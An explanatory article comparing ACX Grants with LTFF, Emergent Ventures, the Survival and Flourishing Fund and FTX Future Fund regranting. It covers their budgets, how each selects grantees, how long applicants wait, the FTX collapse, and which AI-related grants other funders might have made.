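# ACX Grants compared with the Long-Term Future Fund, Emergent Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FTX Future Fund regranting

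## What are the five programs, and how much do they give?

Small grants programs give money to people and young organisations whose requests are too small for a large foundation to consider. Grants usually range from a few thousand dollars to about a hundred thousand, enough for a pilot study or a year of someone's time. EA Funds, which pools donations into themed funds, argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, and that many institutional funders do not take requests of that size. Scott Alexander runs one such program, ACX Grants, through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Its winners have ranged from the developers of a deworming drug to an entrepreneur who offered to generate five thousand novels about AI going well.

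Four other funders have supported work similar to what ACX Grants funds: the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Emergent Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the FTX Future Fund's regranting program. The five programs differ in size and subject. ACX Grants and Emergent Ventures are general programs that make some AI grants. LTFF and SFF came to give mostly to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. AI was one of several priorities for the FTX Future Fund. LTFF and the FTX program no longer exist.

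### Who runs them, and whose money it is

Alexander has held three rounds of ACX Grants, with results at the end of 2021, in early 2024 and in the autumn of 2025. He takes charitable and scientific projects on almost any subject and prefers new ways of changing complex systems, whether through a technical breakthrough, a new institution or a narrow political campaign. Part of the money is his own. For the first round he set aside $250,000 from subscriptions, gifts from rich readers and the sale of a blog post as an NFT, a kind of digital collectible. Outside donors then added $1.3 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*. One donor was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. For 2025 Alexander planned to contribute $200,000 and expected about $800,000 from others.

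Alexander's own share comes from cryptocurrency that readers sent him during the boom, which he later moved into AI stocks. In the 2025 call for applications on Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that he could afford about five more rounds at that rate. To stretch the money further, the same call introduced an experiment in which some startups would receive their grant as a SAFE, a standard contract that gives an investor a claim on future shares. Any profit would go into later rounds. Several earlier grantees had become valuable companies, and Alexander thought it foolish to keep passing up a share of such gains. The team behind the prediction market Manifold received a $20,000 grant in 2021. Manifund, a charity that later spun off from Manifold, has handled the program's payments since 2024.

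The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was part of EA Funds, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. It took donations of any size, and from 2017 its managers granted the money to early, small and speculative projects, at first across all catastrophic risks and then increasingly in AI safety. It closed in August 2026, and EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a seed grant of about $1 million.

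The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, runs Emergent Ventures at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The program began in 2018 with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation, the charity of the investor Peter Thiel. It is still running and has added a branch for India. Cowen backs people, many of them very young, more than organisations, and is open to almost any subject.

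SFF runs grant rounds in which a panel of evaluators, called recommenders, advises wealthy donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The rounds started in late 2019. Most recipients are organisations, because a nonprofit applicant must have charity status or find a charity to host it. A few grants support a single named researcher through such a host. SFF is still active, and for 2026 it added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement to its usual one.

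The FTX Future Fund was the shortest-lived of the five, running from February to November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a few colleagues supplied its money, and it planned to spend at least $100 million within the year. It gave part of its money through regranting, in which chosen individuals received budgets and could recommend grants largely on their own judgement. The rest went out through an open call for applications and through larger grants that the fund's staff arranged.

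### Counting the grants

Alexander publishes a list of winners and amounts after each ACX Grants round. The 2021 round drew 656 applications. The 38 grants on its list add up to about $1.65 million, slightly more than the $1.55 million in funds that Alexander cited in the same post. He also wrote that a few donors had raised their contributions at the last minute, which may explain the difference. The 2024 list on Astral Codex Ten has 33 grants totaling $1.31 million.

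Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. It lists 39 of the grants with amounts, which total $1,645,000. The median is $45,000, and the largest is $150,000 to David Carel for deploying air purifiers in schools. The total includes $50,000 for therapeutic food in Ethiopia that the recipient had not yet confirmed. It excludes the three unlisted grants, so the true total is somewhat higher. The round was well above the $1 million that Alexander had told applicants to expect, and if he gave the $200,000 he had planned, other people paid for nearly nine-tenths of it.

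How much of this went to AI safety depends on where one draws the line. Five of the 39 grants from 2025 have a fair claim:

- $65,000 to Greg Sadler for Good Ancestors Australia, which lobbies on AI policy
- $50,000 to David Rozado for research on political bias in language models
- $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan to explain scenarios about advanced AI to EU policymakers
- $15,000 to Adam Morris to train models to report their own decision processes honestly
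- $5,000 to Aaron Silverbook for the novels, on the theory that models trained on stories of well-behaved AI might behave better

Together they total $165,000, a tenth of the money. Rozado's grant may not belong in this group, because political neutrality is not closely related to preventing catastrophe. Without that grant, the share falls to 7%.

The earlier rounds deliberately gave AI safety even less. In 2021 Alexander sent every application that touched on AI to LTFF, which had offered to judge them and had more money and experience than he did. In 2024 he wanted to stay out of AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, but he made two exceptions: $59,000 for Apart Research, which supports new alignment researchers, and $40,000 for participants in a safety workshop. These two grants made up 8% of the round, or 15% counting Sadler's first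 grant, for Australian policy work that covered AI among other things, and a grant to train journalists, mostly on AI.

These shares are based on each project's stated purpose when it won, but some winners later changed course. Michael Sklar received $100,000 in 2021 to automate part of the approval process for drug trials, but his group turned to AI safety research after the release of GPT-4, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. An Australian political operative who received $90,000 in the same round, with no settled plan for using it, started the work that became Good Ancestors. Counting grants by eventual use would therefore raise the 2021 share from near zero to over a tenth.

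The other programs are harder to measure the same way. Cowen announces Emergent Ventures winners in numbered cohorts, with a line or two on each and usually no amount, so the median grant can't be calculated. LTFF's overall total gives only an average.

| Program and period | Total given | Grants | Size of grant | Share to AI safety | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants, 2021 | $1.65M | 38 | median $40,000; largest $150,000 | almost none when awarded | active |
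| ACX Grants, 2024 | $1.31M | 33 | median $30,000; largest $100,000 | 8–15% | active |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | $1.65M for 39 grants | 42 | median $45,000; largest $150,000 | 7–10% | active; next round expected late 2026 or early 2027 |
| LTFF, 2017–2026 | just under $35M | over 820 | mean about $43,000 | most | closed August 2026 |
| SFF, 2025 round | $34.3M | 88 listed | median about $240,000; largest $2.04M | about 86%, counting all AI work | active; $20M–$40M planned for 2026 |
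| Emergent Ventures, since 2018 | amounts not usually announced | many cohorts | not usually announced | some grants | active |
| FTX Future Fund regranting, 2022 | about $30M by mid-2022 | over 160 | mean a little under $200,000 | one of several priorities | ended November 2022 |

The average grant was almost the same size at ACX Grants and LTFF, about $42,000 over the three ACX rounds and $43,000 at LTFF. LTFF made more than seven times as many grants and had a much larger budget, while ACX Grants funded a much wider range of subjects.

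SFF operates on a much larger scale, recommending nearly as much in 2025 alone as LTFF gave away in nine years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 entries, and 58 of them exceed $150,000, the most that ACX Grants has given to one project. The largest, $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more than the listed total of any ACX round. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), classifies about $29 million of the round as AI funding. By that count, SFF's AI grants in 2025 were worth about 175 times as much as those of ACX Grants. "AI" is a broader category than "AI safety", but no plausible correction for that would close the gap.

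About $9.7 million of SFF's $34.3 million total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give to the same organisation. The remaining $24.6 million or so did not depend on other donors. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, but $1,392,000 of that was a matching pledge.

SFF also grew quickly. Its first round, in 2019, distributed $2 million. The figures in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $19 million for 2021, $18 million for 2022, $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn asked SFF to report with its own grants. All twelve rounds up to 2025 add up to roughly $145 million.

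The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. The main round was to distribute $14–28 million, with recommendations due in September. Three new themes were to receive $2–4 million each, with recommendations due by the end of November. Eight of the twelve earlier rounds exceeded the top of the announced range, and the 2025 round, estimated at $10–20 million, far exceeded it. The new themes may reduce the share that goes to AI, since the fund says the climate and animal welfare rounds are not limited to projects with an AI angle.

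### The end of the FTX Future Fund

By mid-2022 the Future Fund had committed roughly $130 million in grants and investments. Regrantors made well over half of the individual grants but accounted for only about $30 million of the money, while the staff awarded the larger sums. Comparing ACX Grants with "FTX money" as a whole would therefore be misleading, because only the regranting resembled Alexander's program, and even the average regrant was more than four times the size of his average grant.

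In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them because much of the money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably not be able to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

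Grantees who were still waiting for payment lost money they had counted on, in some cases after they had left a job or hired staff. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, invited these grantees to apply to it instead.

Recipients who had already been paid risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law allows the administrators of a failed company to reclaim payments made in the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent at the time and received nothing of comparable value in return. A charitable grant fits that description fairly well, even if the recipient knew nothing of any fraud. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so every grant it paid fell within the two years. The prospect of such a recovery, known as a clawback, left many recipients unsure whether they could safely spend their grants.

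The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return its $1.25 million FTX grant. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and is unrelated to Emergent Ventures, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Individuals with small regrants were in a weaker position, because many had already spent the money on rent and salaries and had no reserves to repay it.

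## How does each program choose, and how long do applicants wait?

In most of the five programs, one convinced judge is enough to get a project funded. Large foundations usually pass a proposal through several people, any of whom can stop it, and all five programs try to avoid that. They differ in where they find their judges and how much time those judges have.

### ACX Grants and Emergent Ventures

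The ACX Grants form takes 15 to 30 minutes to fill in. Alexander reads it, sometimes emails a few questions, consults volunteers who know the field and makes the final decision himself. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (2022), he wrote that he had felt unprepared for the first round. One applicant wanted $60,000 to test possible antibiotics in computer simulations, and another wanted the same amount to study why gender norms differ between cultures. Alexander tried to calculate the expected benefit of each but couldn't, because for all he knew the chance of finding a drug was one in ten or one in ten million. He had a month or two to answer hundreds of such applications.

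So he got help from effective altruist organisations, which lent him specialists in global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future. For biology he put together a committee of five: an ex-girlfriend who worked in biotech, two of her friends, a Harvard graduate student from the blog's comment section and a woman he had once met at a party.

The five biologists' ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Alexander's guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15, and he concluded that they were seeing something real that he could not. By the standard formula for averaging judges, the panel's combined score would correlate at about 0.86 with that of a similar panel of five, so the panel was fairly consistent even though any two members often disagreed. It could still have been wrong, because people with the same training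 can share the same mistakes, and it rated the projects before any of them had results. On three proposals, one evaluator gave the highest possible score and another gave the lowest, sometimes because one was thinking of the good uses of an engineered virus and the other of bioterrorism.

The biologists could judge the science but not the business. A friend of Alexander's who invests in startups looked at one project they had recommended and asked why its earlier backer, an incubator known for funding its teams well, wasn't paying for the next stage. The team's recent reports also no longer mentioned an impressive executive. Alexander hadn't thought to check for such things, and he added the friend to his evaluators. Near the end he cut the five or six grants he believed in least and moved their money to the deworming drug, which most evaluators rated highest.

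Some applicants asked for a token sum so that they could tell richer funders that ACX Grants supported them. This made Alexander nervous, because if each funder trusts the previous one's approval, a careless grant can lead others to give far more money than the grant itself. He also thought that a small program adds little by choosing people with prestigious degrees and famous backers, since someone else would probably fund them anyway. It has to look for promising projects that lack these signals of quality, although he warned that most attempts to choose better than the signals do fail.

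Good projects can therefore lose because Alexander has nobody to judge them, a reason he gave on Astral Codex Ten for some of the 2025 rejections. *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* gives the same reason, along with possible conflicts of interest, for his reluctance to fund AI safety in 2024. He passed on several alignment proposals that he could not fully evaluate, according to *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024).

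Applicants Alexander turned down that year could try an impact market instead, where an investor funds a project in exchange for a certificate. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder may later buy the certificate. Suppose LTFF would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of succeeding. If the conference succeeded, LTFF would pay $40,000 for the certificate, and an investor who had judged the conference better than Alexander did would make a profit.

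Paying the winners was difficult. In 2021 PayPal charged 2–3%, and banks capped large transfers or insisted that a recipient's account did not exist. The Centre for Effective Altruism took over many of the payments, but as a charity it could not easily pay for activism or for a researcher's time off to rethink a career. Alexander handled those payments himself until Manifund took on the work for the later rounds.

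Emergent Ventures depends even more on one person. Applicants can send a short proposal at any time of year, and the form also asks them to name a mainstream view that they fully agree with. Cowen reads the applications and decides, while the economist Shruti Rajagopalan runs the Indian branch. Cowen says he does without a committee partly because one judge can answer quickly and committees tend to settle on proposals that nobody objects to, which rules out many unusual ones. He also favors young people, and argued in a 2018 post on Marginal Revolution that urging one of them to aim higher takes almost no effort and can change the course of a life. On that view, a small grant to a teenager may be worthwhile even if the project fails.

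The experienced grantmakers who advised Alexander mostly recommended giving less weight to hopes that a student will be important in thirty years. They thought it was hard enough to tell whether a project will work. Alexander conceded that Cowen makes such long-term predictions anyway and that this works for him.

Cowen is sceptical about AI risk. In March 2023 he argued on Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the effects of such a large change, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that America should press ahead with AI, partly because China would otherwise get there first. Alexander replied on his blog within days that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to go well. Cowen has still funded some AI safety work, but an applicant whose case rests on extinction risk has to persuade him, because he alone decides.

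### LTFF and the FTX regrantors

LTFF's managers were mostly researchers or people who ran organisations, and they typically worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund and rarely form deep views of their own. One manager investigated each application, colleagues scored it, and LTFF funded it if the average score was high enough.

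That system struggled as LTFF grew, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by Asya Bergal (2023), who became chair in 2021. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Bergal had replaced three rounds a year with rolling applications, which she believed brought in good projects that other funders had no chance to support. The change also left part-time managers with hundreds of separate deadlines. By 2023 a single manager assessed most applications, with Bergal as a second reader, and the fund had gone from a lively forum to a "solitary grantmaking machine". A former manager commented that managers so short of time relied on their personal networks, which gave applicants they already knew a better chance.

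LTFF approved about 30% of applications in the year to March 2023, compared with about 6% in the 2021 and 2025 ACX rounds. ACX Grants is run through a popular blog and accepts proposals on almost any subject, so it attracts many with no real chance. LTFF's higher approval rate therefore doesn't show that it had a lower standard.

The FTX Future Fund had more than a hundred regrantors, with budgets from a few hundred thousand dollars to a few million, and they could recommend grants without one another's agreement. The fund's staff reviewed each recommendation for conflicts of interest, legal problems and the risk of serious harm, but did not normally reassess the project's merit.

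FTX found part-time grantmakers easily and LTFF could not, perhaps because regrantors chose the grants that excited them and worked when they liked, while an LTFF manager had to get through a queue of applications. Bergal considered moving LTFF to the same model and thought it might be easier to sustain, but she expected it to miss good applicants who came in through the form and knew nobody.

### How the S-Process divides the money

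SFF's recommenders are mostly researchers and writers, and in 2024 they included Alexander, according to SFF (2024). Each recommender draws curves for applicants, showing how much good the first dollar would do and how fast the value of further dollars falls. Software then spends each recommender's budget by giving each next dollar to the applicant for whom that recommender values it most. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these determine how much money each of them directs.

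Suppose recommenders A and B each direct $100,000 and take turns spending $50,000 at a time. A values the first $50,000 for project X at 10 and the second at 4, and the first $50,000 for project Y at 6. B values the first $50,000 for project Z at 9 and the second at 5, and the first $50,000 for project X at 7 and the second at 3.

| Turn | Recommender | Best options left | $50,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
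| 1 | A | X at 10, Y at 6 | X |
| 2 | B | Z at 9, X at 3 | Z |
| 3 | A | Y at 6, X at 4 | Y |
| 4 | B | Z at 5, X at 3 | Z |

X and Y receive $50,000 each and Z receives $100,000, although A has no interest in Z and B has none in Y. If the software had averaged A's and B's values, the second $50,000 for Z would have gone to X, which both of them like. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

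The 2025 results fit that aim. Of the 88 entries published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 30 got all their money from one of the round's three panels. One of these was the biosecurity group SecureBio, which got $754,000. SFF also added an artificial recommender that year, which averages everyone's curves and so gives some weight to consensus. It directed about a tenth of the money.

The weakness of taking turns is that A can gain by hiding an interest in X. A would then begin with Y. B would fund Z once, then fund the first step for X, still open at 7, instead of giving Z more money. A would get X funded anyway and have $50,000 to spend on something else, while Z would lose half its grant.

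Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger and four-time recommender, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent, but he thinks the others would notice. A funder who notices can give that recommender less money to direct. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026), who helped build the software, describes a version in which people who want the same grant split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If their budgets were equal, A would then save only $25,000 by keeping quiet about X.

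Applicants find it very hard to predict what they will receive, because Tallinn settles the recommenders' budgets at the end. In 2025 SFF expected the three members of its Freedom Track, a panel concerned with AI and liberty, to direct a total of $2–4 million. They directed $14 million, nearly as much as the six members of the Main Track.

### How long the money takes

Applicants who can't wait for an SFF round may get a speculation grant. SFF gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets averaging around $500,000, and any of them can approve a grant alone. Recommenders in the next round then judge those grants. Suppose a speculator with $200,000 recommends a $50,000 grant. If the recommenders judge that it did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best project in the round, and Tallinn chooses to refill budgets at three times that amount, the speculator gets back $99,000 and has $249,000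 to give. Speculators whose grants are judged poorly end up with smaller budgets.

Speculators therefore have a reason to guess what the recommenders will like, though they don't yet know who the recommenders will be. They sometimes guess wrong, as in 2025, when they had given the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $235,000 by the time the round recommended $85,000. In such cases the recipient keeps the larger sum. When the round recommends more than the speculators gave, SFF pays only the difference.

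These grants also act as a first filter, because only applicants who receive one are guaranteed a place in the main round. Over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026).

| Program | Applications closed | Target | Usual or actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants 2021 | late November 2021 | winners two to four weeks later | 28 December 2021, about a month |
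| ACX Grants 2024 | 29 December 2023 | winners by 1 February, money by 1 March | winners about 9 February, six weeks |
| ACX Grants 2025 | 15 August 2025 | – | winners in October, about two months |
| LTFF | open all year | the applicant's own deadline, where possible | median 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023; mean 54 days over the fund's history |
| SFF main round, 2026 | 22 April 2026 | recommendations in September, money by end of 2026 | rounds usually take six to eight months |
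| SFF speculation grants | open all year | none; a week at the fastest | money usually within a month of approval |

The February date for the 2024 ACX round comes from notices collected in *ACX Grants*, an unofficial archive of the blog. Emergent Ventures has no announced decision dates, and the FTX program had too many separate regrantors for a comparable figure.

ACX Grants is quick only for people who are ready to apply when a round opens. Someone who had an idea just after the first round closed waited about two years for the next deadline, and the gap before the third was nearly 20 months. LTFF was open all year, so it was faster for most people, but a small number of applicants waited a very long time. After the FTX collapse brought in more requests, Bergal changed the form to advise anyone with an urgent need to apply elsewhere as well. LTFF's successor has a full-time team and promises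 to be fast.

SFF's three themed rounds are slower still. Applications for the climate round closed on 10 June 2026, and SFF promised payment by the end of March 2027, more than nine months later. In that time, a young organisation can run out of money or change its plans so much that it is no longer doing the project the recommenders evaluated.

### The 2026 dispute over SFF

In July 2026, while SFF's main round was still in progress, one of its recommenders published *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the author reported that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at 150–200 applications in an hour and rate each for interest, which leaves 18 to 24 seconds for each. The applications were so long that the author thought they had not read any in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. The software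 was full of bugs and sometimes deleted their notes.

The more serious criticism was that some recommenders' curves did not reflect their beliefs. One experienced recommender had entered values implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after the author objected. A member of the round thought they might be this recommender and that the values had made more sense in context, but agreed with the whole critique. The author also suspected that several people had left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults. Still, the author guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget, and considered the fund clearly better than nothing.

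SFF's organiser replied with corrections. Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide up the closer reading. The edit log showed that one of the author's notes had been reverted and three shortened. The bug that had made the skimming task impossible to finish affected three proposals, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The organiser also said that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait until September. The organiser feared that a shorter form would attract careless applications and take attention from good ones.

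Some of these corrections matter, but the main complaint still holds. The organiser confirmed that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 in 2025 and that the required work had not otherwise changed. Writing 50 opinions in 30 hours allows 36 minutes for each, with no time left for skimming or meetings.

Mowshowitz, who took part in the same round, called the specific criticisms valid but still viewed the round positively. He thought SFF had better tools than in earlier years, more money and much stronger applicants, and he would gladly have given his choices far more than the round had to give. He has always spent more than the official 30 hours, sometimes several times as many. In 2026 he already knew many of the applicants and still felt very short of time. He was writing to promote Lightcone Commons, a new platform that also uses the S-Process and would pay him as an evaluator,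 so he had little reason to flatter SFF. The critic was a first-time recommender and had to rely much more than Mowshowitz on SFF's training and software.

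## Which people and projects does ACX Grants reach that the others miss?

Most of the people whom only ACX Grants reaches do not work on AI. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten listed grants of $10,000 for an epidemic reporting system in Liberia, $12,000 for telemedicine in eastern Congo and $50,000 for a secret project to spare the mice that breeders raise as snake food. Earlier grants included $17,000 to breed beetles that can digest plastic and $20,000 for drones that hunt mosquitoes. LTFF had little reason to consider such projects, and SFF requires applicants to be a charity or have a charitable host. Emergent Ventures could have funded any of them if Cowen had liked the applicant.

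Some winners were readers who commented on the blog. One was an Australian lobbyist, another wanted to buy farmland for the tenants who worked it, and a third was a doctoral student at MIT with a method for screening psychiatric drugs. Alexander thinks the call for applications attracted people who would otherwise never have dealt with a charitable funder. ACX Grants' contribution is harder to judge in AI, because more funders are looking for the same people.

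### Why individuals and odd projects are hard to fund

Small grants are difficult for large foundations partly because of the overhead and the number of grants they would have to make. Suppose a foundation spends $3,000 of staff time reading an application, checking references, drafting an agreement and sending the money. That adds 20% to the cost of a $15,000 grant but only 0.15% to the cost of a $2 million grant. To give away $100 million in $15,000 grants, a foundation would also need more than 6,000 good applicants.

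The law adds to the work of funding people and companies. An American charity may spend money only on charitable purposes and must be able to show that it did. Most of that work is already done if the recipient is a registered charity, but for a person or a company, the funder has to work out why the project counts as charitable and then check that the money went there. Charities may also lobby only within limits and may not support candidates for office at all. ACX Grants gave $10,000 to an anonymous politician in 2021 and another $10,000 to one in 2024, and few charities would want to have to justify such grants to the tax authorities. According to *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, the charity that handled donors' money in the first round could not let a donor choose its grants, so Alexander had to pay his own share separately and could deduct only some of it from his taxes.

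Caleb Parikh, who led LTFF, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the grants that most excited its managers also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. He named grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy and advocacy. Some unusual grants also put the reputation of the Centre and of effective altruism at risk, and they took a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh found that he was increasingly deciding what to consider according to what the Centre could handle, and he gave these problems as one reason for closing the fund. A fund's approval rate doesn't count projects excluded in this way, because nobody rejects them.

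Parikh's other reasons were that he and his colleagues saw better uses for their time, and that several large programs for small AI safety grants had appeared since LTFF started in 2017. He also wrote that most of LTFF's grants caused the Centre no difficulty and that the Centre's caution was reasonable. LTFF made more than 820 grants in nine years, so it clearly could pay individuals. But the work wore down people who were willing to do it, and they often cared most about the grants that caused difficulty.

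Alexander has more freedom because he has no institution to protect. If a grant looks silly, the embarrassment is mostly his, and he can use his own money for grants a charity can't make.

### What took over from LTFF

LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it closed. It set aside roughly $0.9 million for the Transformative AI Fund and $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within its old remit, much of it to go through Lightcone Commons.

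The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement. It takes applications all year from individuals and new organisations and typically grants $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It belongs to the same Centre and operates under the same law. Parikh, who now advises it, says he personally did not want to live with the friction and that EA Funds is improving its procedures. The new team has promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, which should show whether it funds as many unusual individuals as LTFF did.

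Lightcone Commons handles the legal problem differently, with a nonprofit for charitable grants and a separate company that signs contracts with recipients who are not charities. Donors on the platform choose whose advice to follow. The first round was to distribute about $20 million from donors including Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. LTFF transferred its open applications there if the applicants agreed. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and was taking applications for a new Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the research organisation Ought.

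Individuals are eligible, but Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. Emergent Ventures has an Indian branch, and in 2025 ACX Grants awarded $30,000 to Chetan Kharbanda, who is trying to interest India's millionaires in effective altruism.

The smallest grants come from a third newcomer, grantmaking.ai. Its opening round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and applicants needed no legal entity, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026). Three reviewers were to decide by 28 July. Most of each application was public. The organisers reserved $100,000 that the people who left the most useful comments could give away as they saw fit. Manifund pays the winners, who must post quarterly public updates.

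Manifund also runs its own regranting program, much like the FTX Future Fund's. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 regrantors. The average grant is about $15,000, barely a third of the average at ACX Grants or LTFF, so Manifund has shown that a charity can make many very small grants.

### The AI grants, and who else might have paid

Of Alexander's AI-related grants, the 2021 grant to Nathan Ashby, the Australian lobbyist, is the hardest to imagine another funder making. Ashby worked in politics and wanted $90,000 for a year of his time. Alexander knew him from the comments section and admitted in the announcement on Astral Codex Ten, "I have no idea what to do with him right now". LTFF might have been interested in the AI work, but the proposal was not yet about AI. An FTX regrantor could have funded him, but that program did not open until two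 months later.

Other funders could more easily replace the two later grants to Good Ancestors, the organisation that grew out of Ashby's work. Greg Sadler received $65,000 in 2024 and the same again in 2025, by which time Good Ancestors had a record to show other funders. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* gives the range for most grants as $100,000 to $2 million. Good Ancestors fits the subject well, and the main difference is that it would have to ask for more money than it asked Alexander for.

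Bengusu Ozcan's $30,000 for work with EU policymakers could plausibly have come from the same call if that call had existed a year earlier. Ozcan works at the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and the grant covers facilities, overhead and a dashboard to accompany the center's scenarios. LTFF was still open in 2025 and supported AI policy. Another funder would probably have considered this work, although funders usually prefer to fund things other than overhead.

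Apart Research received $59,000 in 2024 for bringing new people into alignment research. Although this work is close to the centre of what LTFF and SFF support, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten a year later that Apart seemed to need more money urgently.

Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono received $40,000 in the same round for research by people attending their AI safety workshop, which was already funded. LTFF could have supported the participants one at a time, but Alexander liked the idea of leaving the choice of projects to Lakin and Miyazono. Another $32,000 went to Cillian Crosson for Tarbell Voices, an AI-focused program for early-career journalists. It was part of an existing fellowship, so a larger funder could have supported it without having to assess an unknown person.

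Adam Morris's $15,000 grant is the sort LTFF was set up to make. Morris wants to test whether language models can describe how they reach decisions, build a benchmark for that ability and see what happens when he trains models to do well on it. Accurate descriptions would give researchers another way to check what a model is doing, and might also help with questions about AI consciousness, a topic the Transformative AI Fund is open to. LTFF had long supported individual researchers. Its December 2021 grant report highlights $50,000 for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which LTFF recommended to a private donor.

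David Rozado could have looked for funding outside AI safety. His $50,000 grant is for measuring political bias in AI models, such as whether a model judges a study's methods more harshly when the conclusion goes against its political leaning. In May 2025 the Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, launched a $1 million program for AI that helps people find the truth. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 recipients. Rozado's project fits that program better than a fund concerned with extinction.

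Aaron Silverbook's $5,000 grant is at the other extreme. Some critics argue that stories about dangerous AI could teach models to behave dangerously, because models learn from their training text. Alexander doubted this and joked that, if it were true, someone could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about well-behaved AI. Silverbook and a co-founder, who run a publishing house for AI-written fiction, offered to do it. The grant pays for computing at about a dollar a novel, and when Alexander announced it he was still working out how to get the books into training data. A charity worried about its reputation would find this hard to defend, and the sum is below the Transformative AI Fund's usual minimum. It equals the minimum at grantmaking.ai, which did not exist at the time.

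A few other grants in 2025 involved AI without being mainly about its safety. Simon Chen received $25,000 to improve automated forecasting, and Alejandro Acelas received $24,000 for a tool that helps DNA manufacturers check whether a customer has a legitimate reason for an order. The Transformative AI Fund still accepts biosecurity work that involves AI, so Acelas could apply there too.

### The substitution argument

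Alexander had a good reason to keep most of his money out of AI. In 2021 LTFF told him, "we will fund every single good AI-related proposal you get", and another donor then offered to look at whatever LTFF turned down. Alexander reasoned that if he had an AI project and a global poverty project of equal value, he should pay for the poverty project and send the AI project to LTFF, so that both would happen.

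How much this matters depends on what LTFF would do with the money Alexander saved it. Suppose each project is worth 100 units of good, LTFF has a 90% chance of funding the AI project, and nobody else will fund the poverty project. A grant to the poverty project adds 100 units. A grant to the AI project directly adds only 10 on average, because LTFF would probably have funded it anyway. But whenever LTFF would have funded it, Alexander's grant leaves LTFF with money for the next project on its list. If that project is worth 40 units, his AI grant adds 46 in all (10 plus 90% of 40). If it is worth 90, his AI grant adds 91, so he loses little by choosing it over the poverty project.

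In 2021 LTFF had plenty of money, so the next project it funded would probably have been much weaker than the earlier ones. By 2023 it was short of money, and Bergal reported that it had put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. The hold was temporary, and she expected several of those grants to go ahead after fundraising. During the hold, LTFF could not have kept its promise to fund every good proposal, and extra money for AI would have gone to projects its managers already wanted to support.

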